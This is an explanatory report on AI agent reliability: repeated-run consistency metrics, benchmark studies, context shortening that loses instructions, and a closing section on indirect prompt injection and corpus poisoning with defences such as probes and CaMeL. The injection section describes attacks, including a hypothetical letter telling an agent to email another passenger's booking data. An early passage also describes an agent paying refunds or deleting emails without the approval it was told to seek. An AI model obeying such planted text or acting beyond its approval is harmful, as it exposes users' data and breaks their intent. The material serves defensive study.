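Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 5% risk of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. Success rates would be 72.5% for one-hour tasks, 57.6% for two-hour tasks and 49.1% for three-hour tasks. The risk would appear to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to about 20% in the second and 15% in the third, even though it is constant within every task. The average falls because the hard tasks tend to fail early, so most of the tasks that remain are easy.

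Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is (0.95² + 0.5²)/2 = 57.6%, exactly the success rate for a single two-hour task. If $S(t)$ is the success rate for tasks of length $t$, Zhao's general formula is

$$P(\text{both runs succeed}) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

A constant risk gives $k = 1$. If the risk rises during a task, so that the second hour is more dangerous than the first, $k$ is greater than 1.

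Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The results suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release and for nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results no longer suggested a rising risk for any of those ten.

The risk could rise because agents build on their errors, or because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Zhao's method also requires repeated runs to be independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks to stay the same at every length. Testing the same task at several lengths would test these explanations more directly. Until then, the 37% figure is a useful warning about small error rates, but it shouldn't be used to forecast how a particular agent will perform.

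### How a shortened context can lose an instruction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches the limit, the harness has to shorten the context. It may delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary that a model writes.

Suppose an airline employee tells the agent at the start, "Show me every refund before you send it." The agent works through hundreds of claims until the context fills up and is replaced by a summary. The summary lists the finished and remaining claims but omits the request for approval. Without that instruction in its context, the agent may start paying refunds on its own. Because the summary is sampled text, the instruction may be kept in one run and lost in another. An agent that deleted a user's emails in 2026 had apparently lost an instruction in this way.

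*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how much a small model relies on what its context contains, though it didn't test lost instructions. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to number the records in a long list. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when nothing interfered. Serval then added ten to one of the numbers in the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

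A mistake in a summary could persist in the same way, because the model may have nothing left to check it against. Repeating important information can help, but more repetition isn't always better. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model had made a mistake in recognising duplicates by step 25 of every run. These results come from one small model, and a count is much simpler than an instruction about refunds.

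Shortening the context can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old answers made non-reasoning models less likely to repeat their mistakes. But always deleting the oldest messages is risky, because users often give their instructions first. The harness can keep those instructions outside the part it shortens. For a refund, it can also require the employee's approval before it runs the payment tool, so that the limit still applies if the model no longer has the instruction.

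## How often does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

Most published scores for agents are averages. A tester gives the agent each task in a benchmark, often only once, and reports the share it completed. An average of 75% could come from an agent that completes every task three times out of four, or from one that always completes the same three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. The second agent is easier to use because its owner can send the tasks it fails to a person.

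### Counting repeated attempts

Two measures separate such agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its attempts are independent, the averages over $N$ tasks are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

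For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary average. Over five attempts, three imaginary agents that all average 75% look very different.

| Agent | At least one of five succeeds (%) | All five succeed (%) | Succeeds again after one success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes every task 75% of the time | 99.9 | 24 | 75 |
| Always completes half the tasks, and the other half 50% of the time | 98 | 52 | 83 |
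| Always completes three-quarters of the tasks, and never the rest | 75 | 75 | 100 |

The last column is pass^2 divided by the average. For the middle agent, two runs both succeed on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of tasks, and 62.5 divided by 75 is 83%.

*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, directly measured how often agents repeat a success. Two leading agents, one based on GPT and one on Claude, each tried 20 worlds three times. After a first success, a further attempt succeeded in 34 of 40 cases (85%). After a first failure, it succeeded in 12 of 40 (30%). The random noise also changed between attempts, so the agents may not have caused all of the variation.

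In practice, testers don't know $p_i$ and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $m$ runs, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, which gives 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method overestimates on average. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures.

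According to *Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking tasks, pass^k predicts future attempts only if they are independent and the set-up stays fixed. A vendor's model update breaks that condition, as does a database that still holds changes from an earlier attempt. A high pass@k shows that the agent can find a solution, but according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it does not predict or limit what the model could do after more training.

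### Sixty thousand coding runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much luck affects results on SWE-Bench-Verified, a well-known coding benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects. Automated tests check each solution. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

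Each combination's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A new agent that beats an old one by two or three points in a single run may therefore just have been lucky. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a true difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one.

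Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any combination and slightly increased it for several. Server arithmetic can still change a token when sampling is off, and an agent's run is long enough for the effects of that change to grow. Greedy decoding also made DeepSWE-preview much less accurate in the simpler harness, where it solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, a larger model, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings.

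Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median first difference came at the fifth token with sampling on and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, a model had to change the part of the Django web framework that splits lists into pages. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

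DeepSWE-preview's average success rate in the other harness does not show how consistently it solved each task. It solved 34.4% of tasks on one try, 52.9% on at least one of five and 15.5% on all five. It therefore solved about 37% of tasks on some but not all of the five tries, and about 47% on none. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% at least once and only 0.5% every time. Its actual results fall between that case and perfect consistency, in which it would solve the same 34.4% of tasks every time.

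Devstral-2 was more consistent in the simpler harness, where it solved 63.5% of tasks on one try, 76.2% on at least one of five tries, and 49.1% on all five. In the other harness, at temperature zero, it averaged 35.4%, and allowing five tries raised its score by 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study. So an agent's consistency depends on both the model and the software around it.

### Why average scores stay steady

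An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across runs even when its results on single tasks change a lot. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve reading images and using simulated phone apps. The whole test was repeated three times for two models, which both averaged about 41%. The standard deviation of the average score was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. These deviations are much smaller than the differences between strong and weak models, so a single run is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one.

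The average is steady because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If results on different tasks are independent and $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$, the variance of the number of tasks solved is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and two runs should disagree on twice that many tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 7.5 of the 500 tasks. Squaring 7.5 gives a variance of about 56, so two runs would disagree on about 112 tasks.

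The same calculation for GPT-5.4 suggests that two runs disagreed on about 20 of the 258 tasks, although three runs are far too few for a precise estimate. Some of these disagreements may have come from the language model that Ma and colleagues used as the judge. When it graded the same recorded runs three times, GPT-5.4's score had a standard deviation of 0.95 points.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out in an average score. When several agents repeated tasks, their average scores rose by 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, or fell. But of the 24 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time. For each of the other 12, a tester who saved only one run would have recorded a success or a failure depending on which run it was.

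In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt 100 programming tasks five times each, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest average, with a margin of only 0.4 points for variation between runs, but it was the least consistent on individual tasks, where its scores had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. It earned full credit at least once on 25 tasks, and on all five runs for just one of them.

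Repeating a test doesn't remove all the uncertainty in a ranking either. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that a different but equally reasonable choice of tasks could move a model's score up or down by 3.3 to 5.5 points, while the margin for variation between runs was at most 1.9 points.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, whose four meanings of reliability appeared earlier, tested whether two years of progress had made agents more dependable. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each model attempted every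 task five times, at temperature zero where the vendor allowed it.

The study has twelve metrics, three or four for each property except safety, which has two.

| Property | What the metrics measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded requests | Mostly high for failures and formats; uneven for rewording |
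| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Better calibration; mixed discrimination |
| Safety | Rule-following, severity of violations | Far fewer violations |

To measure whether an agent repeats its successes and failures, the team calculates the success rate $\hat{p}_t$ of each task over the five runs and averages over the $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_t \hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

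The sum adds up the variance of each task's results. Each variance is at most 0.25, so multiplying by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single task, the score simplifies to $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and it would score 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. With enough runs, the three imaginary agents that average 75% would score 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

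Measuring consistency over five runs makes an erratic agent look slightly more consistent than it is. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so its consistency score is 0.2 on average instead of 0. Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint, so consistency figures quoted from that version may differ from the published ones.

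Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more. Agents usually chose similar types of action each time but took them in a different order. Their costs also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA.

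Consistency improved so little partly because the formula counts an agent that always fails a task as perfectly consistent on it. Suppose an old agent always fails 70% of tasks and a new one always succeeds on them, while both vary equally on the other 30%. The new agent is far more useful, but both get the same score. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, deals with this by separating cases that get the same right verdict on every run from those that get the same wrong one.

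### Does an agent know when it will fail?

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could tell which of its results to check. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They grouped the tasks by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its success rate $\bar{y}_b$. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, the calibration score is

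$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

Suppose an agent is 90% confident about each of 60 tasks and completes 70% of them. It is 60% confident about each of another 40 and completes half. The gaps between its confidence and its completion rate are 0.2 and 0.1. Their average, weighted by the number of tasks, is 0.16, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.84.

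Newer models were clearly better calibrated, especially Claude models, but every agent was overconfident on the customer-service tasks. Errors in the benchmark caused some of the overconfidence that earlier tests found on these tasks, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration improved noticeably when the team dropped the 24 faulty tasks.

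An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its owner find the 30% that failed. To help find the failures, its confidence must be higher when it succeeds than when it fails, a property called discrimination. Discrimination improved in newer models on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent ones.

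The improvement on customer service also started from a very low level. For most models, selecting the tasks the agent was most confident about worked no better than selecting tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. With most of the tested models, an airline could not have relied on the agent's confidence to decide which refunds a person should check.

Rule-following improved more. GPT-4o, an older model that can make mistakes, checked the customer-service runs for violations, such as skipped identity checks or unauthorized cancellations. The newest models committed far fewer violations, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers already train for calibration and safe behaviour but pay less attention to consistency. They can't confirm this because the companies don't publish how they train their models.

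### Repeated runs with newer models

Several tests from August 2026 onwards cover newer models. The largest, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and software access requests. A program checked the final state of the databases, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change, however good its reply was. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results for eight runs per task, and the programming test by Vrdoljak and colleagues reports five.

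| Test | Runs per task | Model | Success on one run (%) | Success on every run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| | | Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1 | 15.5 |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 44 |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 31 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 13 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 18 |
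| Vrdoljak and colleagues | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6 | 9 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4 | 15 |
| | | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6 | 1 |

The best agents have become much more dependable. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the business tasks in all 20 attempts, three times the share for Claude Opus 4.6. Rabanser and colleagues found small gains in consistency. Both findings can be true because an agent can go from always failing many tasks to always completing them, while the number it completes only sometimes stays about the same.

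Models still complete many tasks in some runs but not others, and a newer model isn't always steadier. On the financial audit tasks, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had the same average. GPT-6 Astra completed more tasks at least once in eight runs, 76% against 64%, but completed fewer tasks in all eight. The most erratic of the strong models in Li and colleagues' test was Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 51.7%, completing 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs and 10.9% every time.

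Dividing pass^2 by the average success rate gives the chance of a second success after a first. On the audit tasks, it is about 87% for Claude Opus 5.5, 85% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 66% for GPT-6 Astra. After seven successes on the same task, the chance of an eighth rises to about 98% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 91% for Claude Fable 5.1, because an agent is likely to succeed seven times in a row only on tasks it nearly always completes. These figures apply only to repeats of an identical task, and even a slightly different customer request counts as a new task.

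The same model can be consistent on one kind of task and inconsistent on another. GPT-6 Astra completed 46.9% of the business tasks in all 20 runs, which is four-fifths of its average score. On the audit tasks, the share it completed in every run was less than a third of its average score, even though there were only eight runs. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on the programming tasks. But on 48 tasks of one type in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, it completed 18 at least once in three runs and 16 of those all three times. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 23 at least once and 14 all three times.

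The gap was also large in smaller tests. In one setting of *Bank-World*, an agent based on Gemini passed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but passed none in all eight. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that ran a set of web tasks three times succeeded at least once on 65.4% of them and all three times on 43.3%.

The design of the tests explains some of the gaps. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models find hard, and models are more likely to be erratic on tasks at the edge of their ability than on easy ones. In Li and colleagues' test, another language model played the customer and could answer differently each time, so the agent did not always face the same conversation. Real customers vary too, but a company would have to hold the customer's replies constant to measure how much of the variation comes from its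 agent.

### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability is enough to ensure reliability only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep designing harder tests as models improve.

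The definition of pass^k shows to what extent each side is right. An agent with an average of $a$ must score between $a^k$ and $a$ on $k$ runs, with the minimum reached when every task is equally hard. At an average of 99%, it must complete at least 82% of tasks 20 times in a row, so capability does guarantee a good deal of consistency near the top of the scale. At Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5%, pass^20 could be anywhere from 0.03% to 66.5%, so the average reveals almost nothing about consistency.

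Results from current models support the reply. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 scored within a point of each other on one run of the business tasks, but the number of tasks GPT-6 Astra completed on every run was well over twice Kimi-K3's. The argument that tests will keep getting harder is weaker. It explains why agents will continue to be unreliable on benchmarks, but applying an airline's refund rules doesn't get harder each year. On a narrow job that stays the same, a model could become accurate enough that the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time stops mattering.

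Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that tries different methods may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one, and a model in training has to explore to find better methods. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users leave out the metrics for the type and order of actions. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points at temperature zero, which shows that forcing an agent towards its most likely choices can hurt its performance.

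Variety helps mainly when someone can check the results before using them. A programmer can often run several versions of a program and keep one that works, but an airline can't test refunds this way. Vrdoljak and colleagues recommend Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can sample several solutions and test them, because it earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. For users who need the first attempt to be right, they point to GPT-6 Astra, whose results were steadier.

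The evidence for a lasting gap between capability and reliability is also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and acknowledge that other harnesses could give different results. They add that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. The later tests, which cover many other tasks, confirm that one success is a poor guarantee of repeated success. None repeats the original study's comparison of models over 24 months, so the claim that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy still rests mainly on that study.

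Combining so many metrics into one score also requires judgement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses similar metrics but keeps them separate, and recommends setting a minimum result for each before the runs begin. A bank that follows this advice can't offset poor rule-following with good consistency.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions, and none of these scores measures that. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for a general agent, because it may meet any website, tool or request, and people don't agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might issue the right refund after skipping the identity check. Their metrics can compare agents under the same test conditions, but they don't predict how many refunds out of a million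 will go wrong.

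## What happens when retrieved text contains hostile instructions?

The retrieved text in the earlier examples was outdated, irrelevant or contradictory, but nobody had written it to mislead the model. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, can try to control what the agent does. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in that text, and the model follows them even though they didn't come from the user.

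Suppose an airline employee asks the agent to process the day's refund claims. One claim has a letter attached, in which a stranger has written an instruction for the agent to email another passenger's booking details to an outside address. The employee never reads the letter. If the attack works, the agent uses the employee's access rights to look up the booking and sends the details.

### Why a model may obey a document

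*AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated method of attacking agents to test them, writes the context as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is everything else the model reads, including documents, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. The model should follow the instructions in $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as information. An injection succeeds if text in $d$ makes the model act against the intent of $s$ and $u$.

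The formula separates the three parts, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a report in which OWASP, a software security organisation, treats this as the root cause. Developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Unlike a language model, a database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the name can never become a command. Developers can put labels around a document, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has to learn to follow them.

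A model can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to install a tool by following the steps in the tool's manual. So the model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and that judgement, like its others, can vary between runs.

### False documents that contain no instructions

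An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which feed it wrong information while it continues with the right task. Corpus poisoning is a data flow attack in which the attacker plants a false document in the collection that a retrieval system searches.

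If the airline's index included a public travel forum, someone could post that customers have 90 days to claim a refund when the real limit is 30. The agent might then approve late claims while still following its instructions. The retriever offers little protection, because it ranks passages by how well they match the question, and the attacker can write the post to match. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't help either, because the post contains none.

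Repeated runs may not reveal the problem, because the agent can be consistently wrong. The best protection is control over who can add documents. An index that only the airline's staff can edit is much safer than one that includes forum posts, and an agent that searches the open web lacks this protection.

### How repeated attempts help the attacker

Because the model samples its output, the same injected text may fail in one run and work in the next. An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of seeing it fail and may wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

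Attackers can spread their attempts across many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, about ten of the agents that read it would follow its instructions.

Greedy decoding would not solve this. A given attack would either always fail or always work in exactly the same context, apart from differences in server arithmetic. An attacker could keep rewording the text and then rely on any version that worked.

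In practice, attempts are not independent, so this calculation can exaggerate the effect of repetition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. A likely reason for the difference is that, as with easy and hard tasks, an attack often works in some situations and almost never in others. Testers therefore have to make 100 attempts to measure the risk over 100 attempts.

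### How often do known attacks succeed?

Much of the public evidence comes from competitions in which people try to hijack agents. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. Only 3.4% succeeded, but when the organisers retried a selection of the attacks, most models broke nearly all of the targeted rules within ten attempts. Indirect attacks worked better than direct ones, succeeding in 29.8% of attempts to obtain confidential information, compared with 7.8% for attacks from the user.

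*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition devoted to indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some attack strategies worked across several model families. The security company Gray Swan runs these competitions regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers, and held the latest round in August 2026.

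Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a benchmark. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 has 1,804 attacks, each meant to cause serious harm such as data theft or unauthorised payments, in 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Source | At least one success in 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0 |
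| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0 |

The comparison is rough because the models had different safeguards switched on. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate was 4.1% in tasks where the agent operates a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

The results also depend on how recent the attacks are. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol from an earlier version of the benchmark. Both models did worse on the newer version, probably mainly because of the newer attacks, although Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active.

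### What happens when the attacker can adapt?

A fixed set of attacks shows how well a model resists prewritten text, but a real attacker can see what fails and change it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on 1,024 tasks for web-browsing agents. It first tried each original injection, then let an attacker revise it until it worked or the attacker had used 64 attempts. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others to change something in an application.

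| Model | Original attack (%) | Within 64 attempts (%) | Within 64 attempts, attacks that change an application (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 | 7.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 | 28.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 | 59.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 | 83.51 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95.41 | 91.41 |

GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter as often as Claude Sonnet 5 on the original attacks, but more than twice as often once the attacker could adapt. Repetition alone can't explain the increase in GPT-5.5's failures to 65% of tasks. At a success rate of 0.49% per attempt, 64 unchanged attempts would succeed at least once on at most 27% of tasks, so most of the 65% must come from the attacker's revisions.

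Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning. For the September system card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each of them. The table shows the results for models that reason before they answer, with and without the detectors that Anthropic calls probes.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes (%) | Successful attempts, probes (%) | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, probes |
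|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87 | 12.80 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93 | 18.21 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47 | 15.76 | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The high figure for Claude Fable 5.1 is due to a separate safeguard against misuse, which redirects suspected hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguard redirected about 64% of the requests, and this made the product easier to hijack. All the successful attacks came from Opus 4.8's responses, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

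The percentages show that an agent can do well against known attacks and still fail against a determined attacker. They don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the test, as Anthropic describes it, deliberately favors the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and they are more likely to be noticed the more they try.

A perfect score can also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. By September, a stronger attacker succeeded in almost every coding scenario against newer models, though the two tests were not the same. In computer use, resistance improved. Attackers eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, but in only two of 14 against Fable 5.1.

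### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user's message and both above text from other sources. OpenAI strengthens this hierarchy by training the models it releases on attacks from GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models automatically. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing.

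In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time. The rate for indirect attacks fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, but the test may favour the model because GPT-Red's approach supplied attacks for both the test and training. At 0.21% per attempt, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts at most about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks, which came from human competitors, succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time.

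Training a model to resist hostile instructions leaves the agent free to use all its tools, so it needn't reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that training can't guarantee the model will resist an attack unlike those it has seen. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times in slightly different words.

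### Detecting attacks before they take effect

A detector looks for injected instructions separately from the model that does the task. Anthropic's probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In several Anthropic products, auto mode adds a classifier that checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. An attacker then has to get hostile text past the probes and a harmful action past the classifier.

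In the Shade results, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. Detection is therefore most useful when failed attempts have consequences, for example if the operator blocks the sender after the first alarm.

Auto mode did better in a test of browser agents. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and with auto mode none did. However, the attackers had developed their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise it to defeat auto mode. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks can bypass published defences that had looked strong. In its contest for human attackers, an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, so the victim of such an attack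 would get the expected result and might never look for anything else.

Detectors can also block harmless text and keep an agent from finishing legitimate work. Anthropic accepts a similar drawback in its safeguards against hacking, which still trigger on some harmless requests. A low rate of successful attacks therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much ordinary work the agent finishes.

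### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to design the system so that a document can't determine which tools the agent calls. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program called the interpreter.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to read a customer's letter, find the order it mentions and refund the card used to pay for it. The first model receives this request but not the letter, and writes a plan with those three steps. The second model reads the letter and extracts the order number, but it can't call tools. The interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

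An instruction in the letter to send an email can't add that step to the plan, because the plan existed before any model read the letter. An attacker might instead try to change a value that the plan uses, such as the account that receives the money. The interpreter can block this if a rule forbids payments to an account number that came from a customer's document. These protections don't depend on either model recognising the attack.

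CaMeL's protections depend on its rules and interpreter. Somebody has to write a rule for each risky combination of data and tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines its use in companies, notes that the plans use a language based on Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can flow. CaMeL also doesn't check whether a document is true. If a letter gives a valid order number that is the wrong one, or a planted policy gives the wrong refund period, the agent may carry out the right steps with the wrong information.

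*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with attacks, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. The tradeoff is probably worse for work that nobody can plan in advance. A coding agent, for example, often has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next. If it is allowed to choose new tools at that point, text in the message can again influence the choice.

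### Can developers solve the problem within the model?

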